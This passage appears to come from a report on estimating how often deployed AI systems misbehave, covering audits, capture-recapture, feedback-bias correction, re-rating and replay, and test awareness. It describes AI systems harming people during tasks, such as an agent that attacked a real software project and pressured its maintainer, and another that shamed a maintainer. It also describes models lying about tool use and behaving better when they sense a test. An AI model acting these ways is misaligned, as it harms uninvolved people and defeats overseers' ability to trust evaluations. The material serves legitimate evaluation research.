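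An evaluator can select conversations with different probabilities, as long as each probability is known and above zero. In the private chat, the evaluator might rate all 200 reported conversations and one in 500 of the rest, or about 2,000 more. Each conversation in this second group represents 500. If all the reported conversations and 20 of the second group are faulty, the estimated total is 200 + 20 × 500 = 10,200 faulty conversations, or 1.02% of about one million.

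Sampling with unequal probabilities is especially useful for rare situations. OpenAI's figures, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, suggest that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a random sample of 2,000 users would include about three such people. An automatic classifier can flag likely conversations so that they are sampled more heavily, but the evaluator must also sample some that it doesn't flag, or the audit will miss the same cases as the classifier.

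An audit needs access to transcripts, which users and outside researchers rarely have and which privacy rules may restrict even inside a company. It can also catch only the faults that a transcript shows. If an assistant gives bad advice about a file that isn't in the log, a rater may see nothing wrong. Raters can also misjudge the transcripts they do see.

Without an audit, an evaluator who knows the chance that a fault gets reported can estimate the number of faults by dividing the number of reports by that chance. The private chat's 200 reports at a 2% chance give an estimate of 10,000 faults, and the coding tool's 2,000 reports at 20% give the same. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*, and it counts each report as representing similar faults that nobody reported. Errors in the chance affect the estimate, so using 1% instead of 2% for the private chat would double it.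 The feedback rate on a company's dashboard can't be used as this chance, because it is the share of all conversations that drew feedback, whether good or bad. Weighting also can't account for kinds of faults that are never reported.

*Post-stratification* groups conversations, for example by topic, estimates quality within each group, and averages the estimates weighted by each group's true share of use. Suppose coding makes up 20% of conversations but 80% of votes, and chat makes up the rest. If 40% of coding votes and 90% of chat votes are positive, the plain average is 50% positive, but weighting by use gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. This corrects for coding users voting more often, but it assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic are equally likely to vote. If dissatisfied users vote more, the 40% and the 90% are both too low, and reweighting doesn't correct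 them.

### Bounds that assume less

If the evaluator assumes nothing about the silent users, the data give only a range for the misbehaviour rate. In the private chat, the rate could be anywhere from 0.02%, if the 200 reports are the only faults, to 100%, if every unreported conversation was also faulty. The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of worst-case bound, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists it among the methods applicable to incident databases.

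The range narrows considerably if we make the modest assumption that all reports are true and that a fault has a 1% to 25% chance of being reported in each context. The misbehaviour rate is then between 0.08% and 2% in the private chat and between 0.8% and 20% in the coding tool. These ranges overlap, so the tenfold difference in reports does not show that the target behaves worse in the coding tool.

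Worst-case bounds also help when an audit has gaps, though even a small gap can leave a wide range when faults are rare. If raters find faults in 20 of 2,000 sampled conversations but cannot read 100 of the others, the fault rate in the sample lies between 1% and 6%.

Another approach assumes a limit on how much one group over-reports compared with the average. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of use, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then its rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for example, the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions,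 the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

The result depends on choosing b correctly. The coding tool accounts for half of the use but 2,000 of the 2,200 reports, so β is about 1.82. An evaluator who set b at 1.25 would wrongly conclude that the target misbehaves there at least 1.45 times as often as average. The tool's report-to-incidence ratio is 20%, compared with an average of 11%, so the correct b is also 1.82, and the bound falls to 1.

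### Estimating unreported faults from overlapping channels

*Capture-recapture* began as a way to count animals. Biologists catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should match the share of the whole population caught the first time, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. With n₁ in the first catch, n₂ in the second and n₁₂ in both, the estimated population is

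N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

For an AI system, the two catches could be two reporting channels. If 200 faults appear among in-app reports, 150 among support emails and 30 in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 faults.

The formula requires the channels to be independent, meaning that a fault reported in one is no more or less likely to be reported in the other. If the app prompts people who file a report to email support as well, the overlap might rise to 100, and the estimate would fall to 300. If people who have used one channel don't bother with the other, the overlap might be 5, and the estimate would rise to 6,000.

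Dependence can arise even if the channels never influence each other, because some faults are easier to notice in both. Suppose there are 100 severe faults, each with an 80% chance of appearing in each channel, and 900 mild ones, each with a 5% chance. Each channel would contain about 125 faults, and about 66 would appear in both. The formula gives 236 faults instead of 1,000, because it misses most of the mild ones.

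Combining the AIID with the OECD monitor would probably have the same effect. Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on substantially overlapping sources, so a large overlap in the incidents they list would partly reflect shared news coverage. The estimate would be closer to the number of newsworthy incidents than to the total.

With more lists, an evaluator can model some of the dependence between them. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) presents a model that allows for both dependent lists and unequal chances of capture, though it notes that lists with little or no overlap remain difficult to fit. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, and warns of bias if sources define an incident differently. Reports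 about AI have the same problem and are also difficult to match. If two descriptions of one fault go unmatched, the lists appear to overlap less, which raises the estimated total.

### A test of correcting sparse feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested several corrections on data in which every answer had a quality label. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four AI answers to each prompt, scored by GPT-4. They counted an answer as satisfactory if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62% did. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the 49% of interactions that fitted none.

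The researchers then hid the labels and simulated users. The chance that a satisfied user would vote varied by topic, from 2% to 12%. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to vote, and this factor also varied by topic. All votes were accurate. About 17% of interactions received a vote, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the study gives for real products.

| Method | Estimated share satisfactory | 95% interval |
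|---|---|---|
| Labels (the truth in this test) | 0.62 | |
| Plain average of votes | 0.26 | |
| Weighting by each topic's feedback rate | 0.38 | |
| Bayesian model, equal voting rates within a topic | 0.36 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Bayesian model, separate voting rates, weak priors | 0.30 | 0.14–0.53 |
| Bayesian model, separate voting rates, informative priors | 0.55 | 0.38–0.72 |

A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. Under the informative priors, about 7% of satisfied users vote and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to vote, with wide margins around both figures.

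Votes alone cannot determine quality, because each topic has only two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, while the model has three unknowns: quality and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote. Suppose 1,000 conversations draw 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. The counts would be the same if quality were 30% and 10% of each group voted, or if quality were 60% and 5% of satisfied and 17.5% of dissatisfied users voted.

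A good fit is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The model that assumed equal voting rates predicted the vote counts almost as well as the one with informative priors, yet its estimate of quality was 26 points too low. The intervals from the model with informative priors contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, but they were typically 40 points wide. When satisfied and dissatisfied users voted at the same rate, there was no bias to correct, and that model's estimate was off by 12.5 points while the plain average was off by only 2.5.

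The informative priors also closely matched the simulator, in which satisfied users' voting rates averaged 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set their own priors from the dashboard by assuming a quality of about 50%. In their example, thumbs-up votes on 5% of interactions and thumbs-down votes on 10% imply that 10% of satisfied and 20% of dissatisfied users vote. But putting those rates back into the equations just returns the assumed quality of 50%. They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide and cover any plausible level of quality. Priors set in one period might help to detect a later change in quality if voting habits stay the same, but they cannot establish the original level.

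A simulation can show that a method works when users behave as the simulator assumes, but it can't show whether real users behave that way. They may approve of a bad answer because it flatters them, as they did with GPT-4o, or vote in coordinated campaigns. The GPT-4 scores also stand in for human judgement, and the researchers leave testing on a labelled production system to future work.

They recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations whose quality is known. If those conversations are a random sample, checking them is already an audit. About 30 correctly labelled conversations would give an interval as narrow as the informative model's 0.38 to 0.72, and 400 would narrow it to about five percentage points either side of the estimate.

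### Using complaints as leads

One well-documented complaint can establish that a behaviour occurs, however likely people are to report it. In the highest-scoring case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer after the code was rejected. The maintainer documented the episode, and the agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which had not been designed to cause such behaviour. Several other cases involved behaviours that researchers had previously reported only in experiments. Such evidence has to be authentic, and screenshots are easier to fake than links to a chat stored by the provider.

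Complaints can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this as a benefit of adverse-event reporting, since regulators don't have to specify the harms in advance. In 2025, complaints about Claude pointed to real faults that Anthropic's evaluations had missed.

When VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, receives an unusual number of reports of one side effect, this prompts further research into that vaccine and effect. Likewise, when complaints about a coding tool cluster, an evaluator can sample more of its conversations and use the audit to measure how often the fault occurs. The evaluator should keep sampling contexts without complaints too, because users there may be less likely to notice or report faults.

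## Re-rating the same transcripts and re-running the same prompts

An audit of randomly chosen conversations removes the effect of who complains, but its raters can still disagree, and the contexts it compares still differ in users and topics. Two experiments address these problems. In *re-rating*, several observers judge the same transcript, so the system's behaviour cannot explain why their reports differ. In *re-running*, one model version receives the same requests in several contexts, and the same observers judge all the results.

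Child psychologists can only approximate these experiments. They can show several raters the same film of a child, but a parent's report draws on years at home that no other rater saw, and they can't repeat a situation exactly with the same child.

When A and B rate the same transcripts from context c, the context effect cancels:

Y(A, c) − Y(B, c) = [O(A) − O(B)] + [CO(A, c) − CO(B, c)] + error

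When A alone rates re-runs in contexts c and d, A's general severity cancels instead:

Y(A, c) − Y(A, d) = [C(c) − C(d)] + [CO(A, c) − CO(A, d)] + error

The second equation still contains A's slant towards one of the contexts. Hiding the context from A removes any slant that comes from knowing it, such as a prejudice against a particular product, but it does not help if A overlooks faults in code. To detect that, the evaluator needs *anchor items*, transcripts whose quality is already known.

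### How to re-rate

1. Draw transcripts at random from each context. Fix the rubric and the version of every AI judge.
2. Remove product names, complaints, earlier ratings and anything else that shows where a transcript came from or what people thought of it.
3. Add anchor items from every context, for example coding sessions with a planted fault and the same sessions without it.
4. Shuffle everything and have each observer rate all of it independently.
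5. Have each observer rate some transcripts twice. The differences between an observer's two ratings show how much random error to expect.

Blinding can fail because the text often reveals the context. Asking raters afterwards to guess the source shows how often this happened. AI judges seem to do better when they score one trait at a time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a judge that scored one trait per call matched human labels on 65 transcripts better than one that scored every trait in a single call.

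If a user and an auditor disagree about their own sessions but agree when they rate the same transcripts, observer bias probably did not cause the original gap. However, the user may have known something the transcript leaves out, such as that the program crashed an hour later. Re-rating removes this knowledge along with the user's prejudices, so the evaluator has to decide in advance what the raters should see.

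### Blind and informed judges

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) measured how the same information changed both a model's answers and the judgement of those answers. A model answered a question in one to three sentences, then answered it again after reading the views of six fictitious people, who all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. The questions came from three benchmarks, 500 from each: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science). Four small open-weight models both answered the questions and judged the answers, and two OpenAI models also judged the TruthfulQA answers.

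The researchers kept the observer fixed to measure the change in the target, and found that the models' answers depended on context. A classifier that never saw the peers' views estimated the probability that each answer supported the wrong claim, a measure called *false endorsement*. On TruthfulQA it averaged 14.2% when the model simply answered again, 9.0% after six correct peers and 32.6% after six wrong ones. Six wrong peers also more than doubled false endorsement on the other two benchmarks. When one of the wrong peers had a title such as "team leader", the TruthfulQA figure was 39.7%, compared with 25.5% when none had one.

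To measure the change in the observer, the researchers kept the answer fixed. Each judge rated the same revised answer from 1 to 5 twice, once *blind*, with only the question and the answer, and once *informed*, with the peers' views as well. An evaluator who compares a blind rating of the first answer with an informed rating of the revised one gets the sum of two changes:

informed(revised) − blind(first) = [blind(revised) − blind(first)] + [informed(revised) − blind(revised)]

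The first bracket is the change in the answer, as this judge sees it, and the second is the judge's reaction to the peers. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 5 and the revised answer a 2 when blind but a 3 when informed. The answer got worse by three points, but the evaluator would see a drop of only two.

Guerra and colleagues then fitted a model to all the ratings. Each answer i has an unknown quality θᵢ, which depends on the quality of the model's first answer and on the effect of the peers it read. Judge j's rating depends on

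μ = αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ) + γⱼdᵢ

Here βⱼ is the judge's severity, and αⱼ is how strongly the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only to informed ratings. In it, dᵢ is +1 if all the peers were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong. A set of thresholds converts μ into a rating from 1 to 5. If γⱼ is positive, seeing the peers raises the judge's ratings when the peers are right and lowers them when the peers are wrong; a negative γⱼ does the opposite. The thresholds are on a log-odds scale, so γⱼ also gives the change in the odds of a higher rating.

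| Judge (TruthfulQA) | γ | Odds of a higher rating after seeing six wrong peers, relative to blind |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | 1.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | 1.39 |

The effects for the two OpenAI judges come from separate fits, so their sizes are not directly comparable with the others. Since wrong peers did make the answers worse, informed ratings from Mistral overstate the damage and those from Gemma understate it. The average γ of the four open-weight judges is about 0.02, so averaging their ratings would largely hide these biases. A correction measured on one task may not work on another, as Qwen showed almost no effect on TruthfulQA but had a γ of +0.26 on MMLU-Pro and +0.46 on ARC-Challenge. Removing every rating that a judge gave to its own model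 family did not change the direction of any effect.

The model omits whether the answer agrees with the peers, so it can't be used to explain why a judge reacts as it does. When the peers are wrong, a judge that trusts them would mark down a correct answer and mark up one that repeats their mistake. The model also has no term for a judge that becomes harsher whenever it sees any discussion.

Blind ratings were not consistent either. Agreement among the four open-weight judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Differences in the judges' general severity lower alpha, so adjusting for βⱼ could remove part of the disagreement.

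The anchor check revealed another weakness. The judges rated the benchmarks' own correct and wrong answers, first without the correct answer in the prompt and then with it.

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Separation | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

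The usual diagnostics for the statistical model were good despite this, because they show only that the software estimated the model stably, whatever the ratings mean. The study defined its quality scale using anchor ratings that judges made with the correct answer in hand, but they rated the experimental answers without the correct answer. The separation of 1.59 is therefore a better guide to how well they judged those answers than the 3.30, which comes from an easier task, since a judge rating a correct anchor was comparing the correct answer with itself.

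The peers in this study were scripted, and four of the six judges were small models. A stronger judge might react less, but an evaluator can check by having it rate just a few hundred transcripts both ways.

### How to re-run

For a re-run, the evaluator keeps the same model version and observers and changes one feature of the context at a time, such as the system prompt, the tools or the software around the model. The evaluator should alternate between contexts over the same days, in case the provider changes something in the meantime. The observers then rate the results blind, as in a re-rating.

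Suppose the evaluator runs n prompts r times each in both contexts. Let τ² be the variance across prompts in the true difference between the contexts, and σ² the variance between runs of the same prompt. The variance of the estimated average difference is

(τ² + 2σ²/r) / n

With a fixed total of N = nr runs per context, this equals (rτ² + 2σ²)/N, which is smallest when r is 1. For an average over many prompts, adding new prompts is therefore better than repeating old ones. But if the dispute is about a single incident, repeats are essential.

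In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, there is a 31% chance that the behaviour would not appear in five further runs, and an auditor would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who ran the same task twice without seeing it would have very little reason to doubt the original report.

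In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed that run from just before the attack. They started from a summary of the work so far, like those agent software writes when a task gets too long for the model's context. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays the model resumed the task while another AI model simulated its tools' responses, and in others it answered direct questions about the situation.

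With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An auditor who interviewed the model and another who watched it work would have reported opposite things, and each would have been right about the context they saw. Five other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, though for most of them it depended on how the question was worded.

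Replaying one incident can also show whether a behaviour is specific to one model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

A replay is informative only if the target treats it like the original situation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it suspected a simulation too often. Using the real product's software helps, but perhaps not much. Ahlqvist and colleagues placed models inside real coding tools such as Claude Code, then asked each model whether the transcript of the simulated audit or that of a real conversation looked more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose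 it 21% of the time, up from 9% without the tool. For the four other models, the figure never rose above 3%.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI uses re-runs to forecast how a model will behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and tests it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader labels known kinds. The share of replies with each label is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real replies, so a change of observer cannot explain a difference between the forecast and the outcome.

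The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content and most of the rest deception or similar faults. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
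| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. They were best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which tests models on prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

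The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues its own. Then

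actual rate / forecast = [actual rate / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversation inside and outside the simulation, so it measures *environment mismatch*. The second compares two sets of conversations inside the simulation, so it measures *prompt-distribution shift*, the change in what people ask and in the conversations before it. The two can partly cancel each other if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

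Prompt-distribution shift alone caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. For calculator hacking, environment mismatch must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

OpenAI's simulation was a different context from real use. Anyone who compared it with users' complaints about calculator hacking would have seen a large disagreement and might have mistaken it for exaggeration by the users. A simulation can still reveal a fault even if it gets the frequency wrong. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

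The model probably could not have detected the mismatch. In a test with GPT-5.2, a separate copy of the model classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests as evaluations. GPT-5.2's own reasoning included mentions of being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, a similar share of simulated ones and 1.2–26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests. These results concern an earlier model than the one in the failed forecast, but they suggest that a re-run can look natural to the target and still produce different behaviour.

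### When the re-run misses what users ran

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 show how difficult it can be to reproduce users' context. Anthropic eventually found three faults, and each appeared only under a different condition.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and most users kept the new default. A re-run through the API, or with the effort set to high, would not have shown the change. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning began on 26 March and affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A tester who opened a new session and worked without a break would not have triggered it. The instruction to be brief, added on 16 April, had passed several weeks of internal testing because the tests did not detect its effect.

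Anthropic missed the idle-session bug even when testing public builds, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A separate internal-only experiment also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build instead of the test version, which should help catch faults that depend on the build but not those that depend on how long a session has been idle.

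Anthropic reversed the effort change on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April. An evaluator who re-ran users' prompts on 12 April with the latest version would have found none of the three faults, even though the users' complaints were accurate when made. A re-run that doesn't reproduce a fault is therefore weak evidence against the report unless the evaluator can restore the build, settings and session the user had at the time.

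### What replay cannot restore

A transcript records what the model and the user wrote, but often not everything that influenced the model. Files change, web pages disappear and services that failed at the time may now work. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the evaluator wants to measure.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having another AI model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when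 it had all of them, where 50% would be guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. The original session is less helpful when a new model takes a different path, because it contains no responses to the new model's tool calls.

Memory causes a similar problem. If a product keeps notes about a user between conversations, replaying a transcript without those notes gives the model less information than it originally had. A transcript can also contain more than the model originally saw. A log of an affected Claude Code session might include the reasoning that the bug had kept from the model, so replaying the full log would remove the fault the evaluator was looking for.

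Later user turns are even harder to restore because people respond to what the model has just said, so the user's next logged message may not make sense after a new answer. OpenAI's method therefore regenerates only one reply. It cannot show how a user would have responded to the new model over the next twenty messages, which matters for a fault such as growing emotional reliance. Simulating more turns showed no clear benefit in early experiments. The comparison of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on its predecessor's is also somewhat reassuring. Its own conversations include users' reactions to its earlier replies, yet switching between the two sets changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. A larger change in model behavior could affect users more.

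Replay also covers only the conversations that an evaluator can obtain. OpenAI's sample left out API and business customers, users who had not allowed the company to use their data, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so replaying it cannot settle a dispute about what happened in those cases. Rare failures are likely to be missing too. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

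Outside evaluators usually have no access to such logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the public WildChat collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. This is accurate enough to show roughly which faults are common, but not to decide whether a user or a laboratory is right when their reports differ by a factor of two.

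## Testing whether the system behaves differently when observed

Even a re-run that restores a user's settings exactly can mislead if the target can distinguish it from ordinary use. *Reactivity* is a change in a target's behaviour caused by signs that someone is observing or testing it. In people, this is called the Hawthorne effect, which *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses as its model for reactivity in AI.

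If a system behaves differently when there are signs of a test, the difference is genuine context-dependence, because those signs are part of the context. Even a perfect observer would record it. A laboratory that sees little misbehaviour and users who see more can therefore both be right.

However, reactivity can produce the same pattern in the reports as a lenient laboratory. Suppose the target recognises every test the laboratory runs and misbehaves five percentage points less often in tests than in use, whatever the task. The laboratory's figures will then be five points below the users' on every task, as they could be if the laboratory were generally lenient (O). The two causes are confounded because the laboratory has seen the target only in tests and the users have seen it only in use.

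Blind re-rating can separate genuine context-dependence from observer bias, but it can't show why the system behaved differently in the two sets of transcripts. The system may have reacted to signs that it was being tested, or the test tasks may have been shorter, stranger or more tempting than real work. To tell whether it reacted to the signs of testing, an evaluator has to change only those signs.

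### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A target can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. Recognising a test here means only that something in the target distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and describe it as *verbalised* when the target mentions the test in its answer or in the reasoning it writes before answering.

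Developers usually measure verbalised evaluation awareness by having an AI judge search the reasoning for remarks about testing. Such remarks can become rarer even as models recognise more tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two successive Claude models. When asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, while the rate of spontaneous remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking is also imperfect, because the question may lead a model to look for signs that played no part in its original answer.

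Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that scores how test-like a model's internal activity is. Given one benchmark prompt and one real user's prompt, the probe at its best layer scored the benchmark prompt higher more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet an AI judge found no mention of testing in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's scores and the judge's findings were almost unrelated across prompts, with rank correlations below 0.19. The probe may partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmarks and chats, so a high score does not prove that a model recognised a particular test.

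To check such methods against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity with ten probes and two other families of methods, but none worked reliably. When the prompt did not say whether it was a test, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, 5.0% of harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, and 14.8% of prompts from real users. A model without this training may behave differently, but evaluators should not assume that the model they are testing recognises all benchmarks equally or never mistakes a user for a tester.

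How often a model recognises a test also reveals little about how recognition affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. An estimate of how test awareness affected that model's behaviour would have shown whether the evaluator needed to decline.

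### What recognition does to a measured rate

Suppose a target recognises 40% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of those and 6% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) The test then shows a misbehaviour rate of

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%

If nothing in deployment triggers recognition, the target will misbehave there in 6% of comparable situations, half as often again as in the test.

More generally, let r be the share of test runs that the target takes for tests, and q the share of ordinary situations that it takes for tests by mistake. Let m₁ be its misbehaviour rate when it takes a situation for a test, and m₀ its rate when it does not. Then

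deployment rate − test rate = (r − q) × (m₀ − m₁)

If the target mistakes 20% of ordinary situations for tests, the deployment rate in the example falls from 6% to 5%. The formula also shows that a test does not have to be undetectable. The gap closes if the target mistakes ordinary use for a test at least as often as it recognises a real test, or if thinking it is being tested does not change its behaviour.

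This assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempting the scenario is. The runs that a target recognises may be the crudest ones, which offer an obvious chance to cheat. Let x be the rate at which the target would have misbehaved in the recognised 40% of runs if it had not recognised them. If q is zero, the deployment rate for the same mix of scenarios is 0.4x + 0.6 × 6%.

| The recognised scenarios | x | Deployment rate |
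|---|---|---|
| Are as tempting as the others | 6% | 6% |
| Are less tempting, and recognition has no effect | 1% | 4% |
| Are much more tempting | 16% | 10% |

The test results are identical in every row. If x could be anything from 0% to 100%, the deployment rate could be anything from 3.6% to 43.6%.

Some researchers drop the runs in which a model mentions testing and recalculate. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this when comparing how 15 models' reasoning treated preferences from a user and preferences that came through a tool. The difference remained, and for Kimi K2.6 it grew from 0.215 to 0.241. The paper treats this as evidence that test awareness is not the sole explanation, but notes that errors by the AI judge and selection effects remain possible.

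Dropping runs also corrects too little if the target often recognises a test without mentioning it. If the target in the example mentions only half the tests it recognises, the evaluator will drop 20% of the runs. The misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs is (0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 6%) / 0.8 = 4.75%, still well below 6%.

### Changing one sign at a time

In a *cue-toggling* design, the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without one sign that the system is being tested. Both versions are equally tempting, so temptation cannot explain a difference in the system's behavior.

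In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The odds of cheating fell by a factor of 6.8 for the newer model and 1.2 for the older one. Peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and picked this line as the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier experiment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate public benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour on obvious traps may not carry over to other tasks.

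An extra line can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore recommends control versions with neutral changes, and several templates for each task. A neutral line of the same length would show how much of peralice's effect came from simply adding a sentence.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of their scenarios independently and at random, which allowed them to estimate every effect from the same runs. One feature was whether the scenario implied that a human would review the AI's actions. Others, such as the date, served as a comparison for how much incidental changes matter. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments and fitted the equation

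log odds of misbehaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

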